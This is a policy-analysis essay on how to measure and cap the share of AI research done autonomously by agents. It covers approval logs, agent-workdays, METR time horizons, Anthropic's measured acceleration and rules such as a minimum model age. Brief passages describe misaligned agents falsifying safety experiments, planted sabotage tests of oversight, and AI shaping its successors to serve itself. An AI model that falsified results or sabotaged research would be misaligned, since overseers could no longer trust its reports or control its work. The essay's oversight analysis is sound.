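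The objection is weaker for the largest decisions. A company can have ten people spend a week on whether to start a frontier training run, but it can't do that for each of a thousand code changes. Even so, the memo those ten people rely on may have been drafted by an agent, from experiments that other agents ran with code that nobody read. Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned agents could falsify the results of critical safety experiments, and an accidental bug could mislead people just as badly. Either could lead careful people to approve the wrong run after a week of discussion.

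One way to make approval more than nominal is to hold named people responsible for it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and relied on it less. A log could also record how long approvers took and how often they refused. An approver who accepted 500 out of 500 proposals in two minutes each was probably not reviewing them, whereas one who accepted all 12 after long discussions may have received good proposals. Bodkin and colleagues also propose that auditors question the responsible staff directly and that the work stop if nobody can explain it.

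Another approach is to test the approvers with deliberately flawed proposals. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for a company's whole oversight system, in which the company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results and measures how often its oversight catches the AI. If people approved every decision at a laboratory but caught only three of ten planted flaws, the laboratory's autonomous decision share would be zero, but seven in ten serious mistakes could get through. The test would have to run in a realistic copy of the company's systems to avoid real damage, and reviewers who knew they were being tested would probably read more carefully than usual.

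## Labor hours: agent-workdays and human-time equivalents

Counting approvals leaves out how much work agents do between one approval and the next. A cap on labor would measure that work in hours and compare it with the hours that people put in. OpenAI has published a figure of this kind. In mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below that of human labor. As an autonomous share, the August figure is

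3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 1) = 76 percent

OpenAI updated its figures in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October, which would make their share of labor hours about 85 percent. A laboratory under a 50 percent cap could have gone from compliance in May to a large violation by August. But these figures are weak evidence of how much research the agents completed.

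OpenAI describes agent-workdays as "of effort", but it counts running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 eight-hour workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours, spread over many agents running at once. The total includes subagents, which other agents start to help with a job. If an agent waits an hour while four subagents work, the log may show five agent-hours.

Running time, like a token count, includes failed work, and changes in speed also distort it. If faster chips let the same agents do the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.55 and the share from 76 to 61 percent, even though the laboratory would get its results sooner. A cap on running time would therefore allow more work as research sped up.

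### Three ways to convert agent work into human hours

A regulator could convert the agents' work into hours in at least three ways. In each case, H is the number of hours people worked and X is the agents' contribution:

autonomous share = X ÷ (X + H)

For **running time**, X is the sum of the hours that all agents ran.

For the **human-time equivalent of accepted output**, X is the total number of hours a skilled person would have needed to do the tasks whose results the laboratory accepted, so failed attempts add nothing.

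For **hours saved**, X is H₀ − H, where H₀ is the hours people would have needed without agents to do the work they would have done anyway. Time spent instructing agents and checking their results reduces the saving.

Suppose a team of ten works 80 hours in a day while its agents run for 248 hours, which is OpenAI's August ratio. The results the team accepts would have taken skilled people 60 hours, but 20 of those hours are for extras that nobody would have produced without agents. The other results would have taken 40 hours. People spend 15 of their 80 hours on instructions, checks and failed attempts, so the agents save them 25 hours (40 minus 15).

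| Conversion | Agents' contribution | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 248 hours | 76% |
| Human-time equivalent of accepted output | 60 hours | 43% |
| Hours saved | 25 hours | 24% |

A 50 percent cap would stop this team if the regulator counted running time, but the team would be well below the cap if the regulator counted hours saved.

Real cases diverge even more. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days, so each agent-hour replaced 8 to 12 human hours. In another, two researchers worked for about a week on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, or 100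 agent-workdays. At the same pace, the researchers would have needed about 340 hours to get as far, which would make an agent-hour worth less than half a human hour. But they might have got stuck at 30 percent, and then no number of human hours would be equivalent. A fixed exchange rate between agent-hours and human hours would be badly wrong for at least one of these projects.

The human-time equivalent can also be large when the work saves no hours. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, or roughly 1,000 workdays. If the engineer spent the whole month on it, the autonomous share by human-time equivalent would be 98 percent. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they saved no hours and took some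 of the engineer's time.

The best measure for a cap depends on the danger it is meant to address. Hours saved are the most relevant to concerns about speed, because they measure how much sooner people finish the work they planned. For oversight, the extra work matters too, since someone still has to review 800 fixes that nobody would have written by hand. The human-time equivalent therefore seems the best compromise of the three, if someone can estimate it.

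### Estimating the human time

The most developed method comes from METR. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR first has people with the right expertise do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

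probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. Both t and h measure how long people take, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might need only 40 minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours.

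In March 2025 the longest time horizon for AI models was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a laboratory that gave its agents the longest tasks they could manage could multiply the human-time equivalent of each task by about ten in a year without increasing the number of tasks.

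The same progress makes human time harder to measure. Most tasks behind the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that by January 2026 even an updated set had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. A 27-hour task takes a specialist more than three working days, and METR needs several specialists per task because people differ. For the November update, METR added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

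*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to estimate how far off such estimates could be. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the exact human time, leaving out those who failed, and uses a rule of thumb where nobody succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, though ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

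This is reassuring for forecasters, who care mostly about the trend, but much less so for a regulator, who has to compare the level itself with a limit. For the ten-person team, an error by a factor of 2.3 would put the human-time equivalent anywhere from 26 to 138 hours and the autonomous share from 25 to 63 percent.

A regulator also can't infer from a model's benchmark score how much work it does in a laboratory. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with internal data that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Some of the gap may also come from different definitions of success and from extrapolating METR's scale from other benchmarks.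 METR found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

In one of the November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Because the definition counts only "accepted" work, those designs would add zero hours to the human-time equivalent, even if each would have taken a person a week.

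Counting requests instead would be easier but misleading. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used an automated pipeline to estimate how long the tasks people give OpenAI's coding agent would take an experienced person. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. But a request doesn't show whether the agent completed the task. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of delegated research tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range without help. At that rate, researchers who delegated 100 six-hour tasks would request 600 hours of work and receive about 210 without stepping in.

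Someone also has to estimate how long each task would take a human. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to sort its tasks by estimated human time, which is fine for following a trend. Under a cap, a company would gain by choosing a classifier that assumes its engineers work quickly. If the estimate for every task fell from six hours to four, the agents' measured contribution would fall by a third, and an inspector would need specialists to prove the estimates wrong.

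### Tasks with a human intervention

A task that an agent finishes may still include human work. Between January and July 2026, over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks included some. The share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October, from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of this length and from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate.

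Suppose agents complete 100 tasks of six hours each, and an engineer steps in for 15 minutes on 55 of them. If a regulator credits the agents with every finished task, they did 600 hours of work. If it subtracts the engineer's time, they did about 586 hours. If it counts every task with an intervention as human work, only the other 45 tasks count, for 270 hours.

Crediting the agents with everything overstates their independence, because a task might have failed without those 15 minutes. The strict rule would be easy to exploit, since one needless comment could remove six hours from the count. Subtracting human minutes is harder to exploit, but it treats all minutes as equal, whether the engineer used them to correct a typo or to point out that the whole experiment tested the wrong thing.

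Dividing each task at its interventions might work better. If an agent worked alone for four hours, received a correction and worked alone for two more, the task would be divided into two unattended stretches. A regulator could count only stretches above some length, such as three hours. A trivial comment would then shorten a stretch without turning the whole task into human work, although a company could still avoid the count by scheduling comments every two hours and 55 minutes. This method also has the same weakness as counting running time, because a faster agent gets more done in each stretch.

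### Why people misjudge the hours they save

Counting the hours saved by AI avoids the question of who deserves credit for a task, since only people's time matters. But to calculate the saving, a company has to know how long the same people would have taken without AI, and people estimate this poorly.

In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they were allowed to use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

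The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its slowdown is not evidence about the agents of late 2026. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant. For work that would have taken 100 hours without AI, they would have reported saving 20 hours when they had lost 19, so a cap that relied on their reports would have counted lost time as time saved.

By February 2026, METR was redesigning its repeat of the trial because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably tasks on which AI saved a lot of time, so the remaining ones would understate its effect. For developers who had returned from the first trial, METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 percent, but the uncertainty range was from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent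 increase. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also points to work on estimating time savings from the transcripts of coding agents. Transcripts are plentiful and using them doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but someone still has to guess what the person would have done without it.

A company could simply ask its staff, as Anthropic did in March 2026. It polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, so the answers correspond fairly closely to hours saved. If people produce m times as much in the same time, then

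autonomous share = 1 − 1/m

and a multiple of four gives 75 percent. This is almost the same as the 76 percent from OpenAI's running time, but the agreement is a coincidence between two companies and two different quantities.

Anthropic expects that the true multiple was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings on overestimates. In the 2025 trial, the developers' belief implied a multiple of 1.25, but the measured multiple was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their true multiple would be about 2.7 and the share 63 percent. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but the size of the error would determine whether the share exceeded a 70 percent cap.

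The wording of a survey also matters. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, not how much faster they worked. METR notes that the two answers can differ if AI changes what people work on. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but gain little value because the dashboard is only slightly useful.

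METR criticized a survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, not the March poll. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, which would hardly matter in a large survey. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. A larger and better-worded survey would be more useful for monitoring, but staff would still have an interest in the result if a high answer could force their employer to switch off its agents.

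### When nobody works without AI

Both the human-time equivalent and the hours saved depend on how long the work would take without AI agents, and each year fewer people can estimate that from experience. A researcher hired in 2026 may never have trained a model without an agent's help. Researchers who have may be out of practice, so if METR timed them today, they might need ten hours for a job that took them six in 2024. The human-time equivalent of the agents' work would then rise by two-thirds, even though the agents did the same work.

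Some tasks also have no earlier human version to compare with. Nobody knows how long a person would take to coordinate 40 simultaneous experiments by hand, because no laboratory would have organized the work that way. Chan and colleagues describe a related gap in staff surveys. Once agents fully take over a task, researchers may stop considering it part of their job and leave the time saved out of their answers.

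Company safety policies already use comparisons with human workers. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant, comparable to a mid-career research engineer, measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. Both this threshold and Anthropic's, which is two years' progress in one, trigger safeguards rather than a cap.

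Fixing the baseline at 2024 keeps the threshold from drifting upward as everyone gets used to better tools. But OpenAI can no longer measure how much its researchers would get done under 2024 conditions, and the projects, the code and many of the people have changed since. One of the two tests for the framework's "Critical" threshold uses a more durable comparison. It checks whether a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the calendar time it took in 2024. Release dates from 2024 are on record, though what counts as a generation is debatable.

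A regulator could preserve a baseline for human time by collecting it early. It could have specialists do several hundred research tasks without AI, record their times, and require every company to use those times for similar tasks. METR's recorded times are already a small collection of this kind. The reference times would become less relevant as research changed, as a fixed list of tasks would, but they would come from people who had done the work.

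OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If six people with agents are as good as ten without them, the agents do the work of four people, or 40 percent of the total. Measured by running time, the agents' share at the same company was 85 percent in October. The trade is hypothetical, and the answers depend on how people feel about losing colleagues. Still, asking people to choose between two things they know today seems more promising than asking them to imagine their 2024 selves.

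### Counting the human hours

The human side of the fraction seems easier to measure, since companies know whom they employ. Chan and colleagues propose two metrics that could supply it. For Metric 8, software would track how researchers spend their time, and an AI system would sort what is on their screens into activities. These include research itself, such as designing experiments, writing code and reading papers, and work with AI, such as giving agents instructions, reviewing their output and debugging their behavior. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity.

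If researchers moved from the first group of activities to the second, Chan and colleagues would take it as strong evidence of automation. The figures would also include the time people spend instructing agents and checking their work, which is needed to calculate hours saved. And they would show how much time people spend on oversight, which can't be seen from a total of hours.

But like work logs, the software misses thinking done away from the screen, and it can't detect whether someone is paying attention to the code they have open. Time can also shift between activities because the company changed its priorities. Constant tracking would raise privacy concerns among employees. Under a cap, the employer would also have an interest in how the software labeled employees' hours. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as moderately feasible and expect tracking to get easier as AI tools automate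 it.

Metric 11 is the number of AI researchers, by team and seniority, and the spread of their performance. Personnel departments already have most of this data, and outsiders can estimate some of it from sites such as LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues exclude staff who build products on existing models and staff in business, legal and marketing roles. OpenAI's category of "researchers" is broader, and under a cap, every extra person in it would increase the agents' allowance.

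The effect is large at current ratios. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and its agents run for 3,100 agent-workdays a day. To meet a 70 percent cap without switching off any agents, it would need the hours of 1,329 people. It could hire 329 researchers, or transfer 329 product engineers to the research organization without changing their work. To meet a 50 percent cap, it would need 3,100 people, which even a rich company would find hard to reach by reclassifying staff.

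A company can add human hours to the total without adding any work. An employee who sits beside a running agent all day adds eight hours, even if they do no research. Existing staff could also report longer days. If 1,000 researchers logged ten hours each instead of eight, the agents' share, measured by running time, would fall from 76 to 71 percent.

Hiring would add to the company's capacity for oversight if the new people checked the agents' work. A regulator could encourage this by counting only the hours people spend on research or review, using records like those from Metric 8, and by inspecting a sample of the reviews. The company would then get no extra allowance for merely keeping people on the payroll.

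Headcount alone is a poor measure of how much work agents do. It can fall because a company runs short of money, and it can rise during automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, because agents make each person more productive while research still depends on people for some activities, such as setting its direction. A company would then have a good commercial reason to hire more researchers and run more agents, which could leave the autonomous share unchanged.

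## Anthropic's automation shares and its measured research speed

A cap meant to slow AI progress is based on the assumption that research speeds up as agents do a larger share of it. Anthropic is a good place to check this because it has published several figures for the share of its work that agents do, and it has let METR estimate how fast its models are improving.

### How much of the code Claude writes

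In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure covers only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the tracing has gaps. Ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth of the code.

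Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code as before, but *When AI builds itself* gives two baselines for that figure. The introduction compares 2026 with 2021–2025, while the body compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. These baselines differ because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose in 2025. For example, if engineers merged twice as much code in 2025 as in 2024, the 2021–2025 average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The 2024 baseline seems more reliable because Anthropic ties it to an exact measure, the lines of code a typical engineer merges per day.

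The two figures together suggest that much of Claude's code adds to what engineers write instead of replacing it. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80 percent of them, the engineer still writes 160, more than in 2024. If Claude writes 90 percent, the engineer still writes 80. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and in its March poll the median employee estimated a fourfold gain.

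The share of code written by Claude doesn't measure autonomous work either, because engineers direct and review much of what Claude writes. In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development but did none of it fully autonomously.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to July 15, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in a private version that METR could read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

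The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold at two. The company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it.

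METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration.

### What METR measured

METR published its own assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves. To place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public models, they could use the date when most employees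 got access to it.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also found that Anthropic's benchmark gains over the past year were about equal to those of the previous two years, from October 2023 to October 2025 (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

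Other reasonable choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

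METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the 80 percent tentative. If the speed of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to what Anthropic said in August about AI's effect on its research, so the estimates of "twice as fast" and "not yet twice as fast" conflict less than they seem to.

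Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI, as Cotra notes. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. A regulator enforcing minimum shares would need that kind of check.

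Bot Mutiny lists two possible conflicts of interest that METR disclosed. METR could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions, and one team member discussed a role with Anthropic and received a job offer, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

AECI may also miss some of the progress that matters most for automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unreleased model that scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI than Mythos 5, roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the unreleased model scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic didn't give the model many general skills because the company meant to use it only internally.

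Another way to track speed is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, so AI could greatly speed up that stage without affecting the curve.

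### Did speed follow the share?

Progress accelerated around October 2025. As late as February 2026, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development, so the acceleration seems to have begun before agents led any appreciable part of the work. The fully autonomous share was still zero in August. METR believed in November that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

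A cap on fully autonomous work would therefore have allowed all of Anthropic's acceleration. Most of the gain apparently came from AI that people directed and corrected, which such a cap doesn't cover. AI's share of merged code fits the timing of the acceleration better, since it rose from almost nothing to more than 80 percent between early 2025 and May 2026. But data from one company, with one change in its trend, isn't enough to establish which share, if any, determines research speed.

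### Why most of the code is not most of the time

A laboratory can automate most of its coding and move only twice as fast if people still need as long as before for everything else. The full form of Amdahl's law lets AI speed up part of the work without finishing it instantly. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of work sped up (p) | AI is 3 times as fast | AI is 10 times as fast | AI finishes instantly |
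|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.9 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The last column gives the ceilings from the simpler form of the law, which double as the automated share goes from 80 to 90 percent and rise tenfold from 90 to 99. If AI is only three times as fast as people, the same increases make little difference to overall speed. A regulator who knows the share but not s therefore can't tell whether ten more percentage points are harmless.

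Many combinations of the share of work that AI speeds up and the size of the speedup would double research speed. If AI sped up 80 percent of the work, it would have to do that part only about 2.7 times as fast. One Anthropic employee said that models now implement, test and evaluate people's ideas about an order of magnitude faster than before. If the speedup were tenfold, it would have to apply to about 56 percent of the work to double research speed.

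In the formula, p is the share of research time that the automated work took before AI. This is different from the share of code Claude writes, because coding is only one part of research. Suppose coding used to take 40 percent of researchers' time and Claude now does four-fifths of it instantly. Then p is 32 percent, and research can run at most about 1.5 times as fast as before.

Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain its bottleneck in human code review. The company has a similar bottleneck with ideas, tools and simulations, because employees working with highly capable models now produce far more of them than it can pursue. Some of this is new work, which Amdahl's law doesn't cover because it assumes a fixed set of tasks. The law also doesn't account for a company's ability to run many projects in parallel.

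People can also move to the work that AI does badly. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, staff could spend most of their time on that and each steer much more research. A researcher who goes from spending 5 percent of their time on direction to spending all of it can direct 20 times as much work, which is the maximum speedup when the automated share is 95 percent.

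### From faster researchers to better models

Cotra estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's staff if it has doubled the pace of capabilities progress. The estimate takes into account that faster researchers still have to wait for experiments and that better algorithms are only one source of progress.

A model's capabilities depend on how much compute goes into training and how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose more compute and better algorithms each used to add one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds one unit, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to triple. Cotra estimates that it must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but she widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

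Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of the desired acceleration, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labor. (This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and experiments.) New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra guesses about 10 times for the present, with a lot of uncertainty. She notes that Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

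The same reasoning can convert a share into a speed. If AI instantly did 90 percent of what researchers used to do, labor would be 10 times as productive. Algorithmic progress would then be √10, or about 3.2, times as fast, and total progress about 2.1 times as fast. This assumes that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and it ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Total progress would be 1.6 times as fast with a share of 80 percent and 5.5 times as fast with a share of 99 percent. A doubling in speed could therefore be a sign that AI already does or speeds up a very large part of the labor, even though agents lead only about a quarter of the work.

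### The last human task

Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human job could barely show in the measurements, and Amdahl's law explains why. Suppose agents do 95 percent of a laboratory's work 100 times as fast as people did, while people still choose the research directions, which used to take the other 5 percent of the time. The laboratory then runs about 17 times as fast as it did without AI. If agents also take over choosing the directions, at the same speed, it runs 100 times as fast, an almost sixfold increase from a rise of only five percentage points in the automated share.

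This would be the biggest problem for a count of tasks. Choosing a research direction might be a single entry on a list like Anthropic's, which has 378 tasks at its most detailed level, so automating it would raise the automated share by about a quarter of a percentage point. The amount of agent inference would also change little, since choosing a direction takes little computation.

Labor hours have the same weakness, because choosing a direction takes few hours. Also, near the top of the scale, small differences in the automated share of labor can mean large differences in speed. A regulator could reduce this problem by limiting the ratio of agent work to human work instead of the percentage, because the ratio is always one less than the ceiling on speed. The regulator would have to measure agent work by the time humans would need to do it, not by how long the agents run.

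The autonomous share of experiment compute might rise sharply if agents started large runs without approval, but not if people kept signing off on the agents' choices. A count of consequential decisions has this problem least, as long as it includes decisions about research direction and human approval is more than a formality. A limit on all compute for capabilities research avoids the problem by restricting the number of experiments, whether people or agents choose them, although agents might choose better ones.

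It is hard to say how close Anthropic is to removing its last human bottleneck. Its researchers described "signs of life" to METR, hints that AI could soon make significant autonomous contributions to model training. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public has only METR's conclusion.

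### If the acceleration doesn't compound

A high automation share is most alarming if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cotra considers this a reasonable default, and says a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. There are several reasons to doubt it.

Anthropic's faster progress may have been a single jump, with a big improvement at Mythos and the usual pace otherwise. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support this reading. He was skeptical of it and thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule it out, since adding the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

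Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real research. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predict. METR similarly cautions that its own result covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that messier work may not have sped up as much. AI may still have helped Anthropic's researchers, but these doubts weaken the case that a rising AECI score means AI research is accelerating itself.

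Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls. Exponential growth may be the steep part of an S-curve, good research judgment may require a new idea, not just more compute and data, or chips and electricity may run short. The company considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same kind of curve.

If the doubters are right, a laboratory where AI does 80 or 90 percent of the work has had a one-time speedup, and a cap would block useful research to prevent an explosion that wasn't coming. The doubters could still favor a cap for oversight, because people have to understand and control the agents' work even if progress stays at twice its old rate.

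The doubters can also argue that ideas are getting harder to find. In Cotra's account, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new, faster rate. If the speedup stopped growing, progress would drift back toward the old rate. A cap could have the same effect if it actually limited the share of work that AI speeds up. If that share were held to 80 percent, labor could never become more than five times as productive, however good the agents became. This ceiling holds only if the cap counts work where AI assists people and weights each task by the time it took before AI. Neither Anthropic's share of merged code nor its share of work led by Claude does both.

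## Limits that use no share

Several proposals would limit automated research without calculating what share of research is automated. Their advocates can argue that calculating a share requires a definition of the total, a line between assisted and autonomous work, and usually weights for the most important tasks. These rules also leave companies no total to inflate with easy tasks, idle staff or extra experiments. One would limit the age of the models that do research, and another would limit their capability. A third would stop work that nobody can explain, and a fourth would cap the estimated risk.

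### A minimum age for research models

As an alternative to its 70/25/5 split of computing power, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that are at least nine months past the end of training when they do AI research. The rule covers assistance as well as autonomous work, so nobody has to decide whether five minutes of human approval makes a task count as human work. It also doesn't require adding up tasks, chip-hours or workdays. Inspectors still need to know when each model finished training, what staff and agents used it for, and whether that use counts as AI research.

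The training date is hard to define because companies keep updating their models. If every update resets the date, a company that fixes a fault in an old model loses the use of it for nine months. If updates don't count, the company can teach an old model new skills and keep the old date.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei argues in his November essay, quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), that even a short delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives people more time to study the model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company calls the wait an experiment and that it could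 get longer over time. Amodei proposes that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

METR's time horizons can be used to estimate roughly how far each wait puts the permitted models behind the newest one. If the horizon doubles every d months, the newest model can complete tasks 2^(wait ÷ d) times as long as those the newest permitted model can complete. METR currently estimates that d is 3.6. The last column assumes that progress becomes twice as fast.

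| Wait | Ratio of horizons, doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio of horizons, doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 90 days | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 32 |

Real models arrive in jumps, so the ratios are only averages. They still show that an age rule restricts research more when progress is faster, which is one of its attractions. The AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion may accept the rule for this reason, since they expect it to be a small burden. Compared with fixed shares of compute, the rule would slow progress less at low capability levels and more at high ones, where the group thinks extra time is most valuable. It would also delay when AI systems become able to sabotage research or shape their successors to serve themselves. The public would probably get each model before the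 company's own researchers could use it, so outsiders would have a chance to find its faults.

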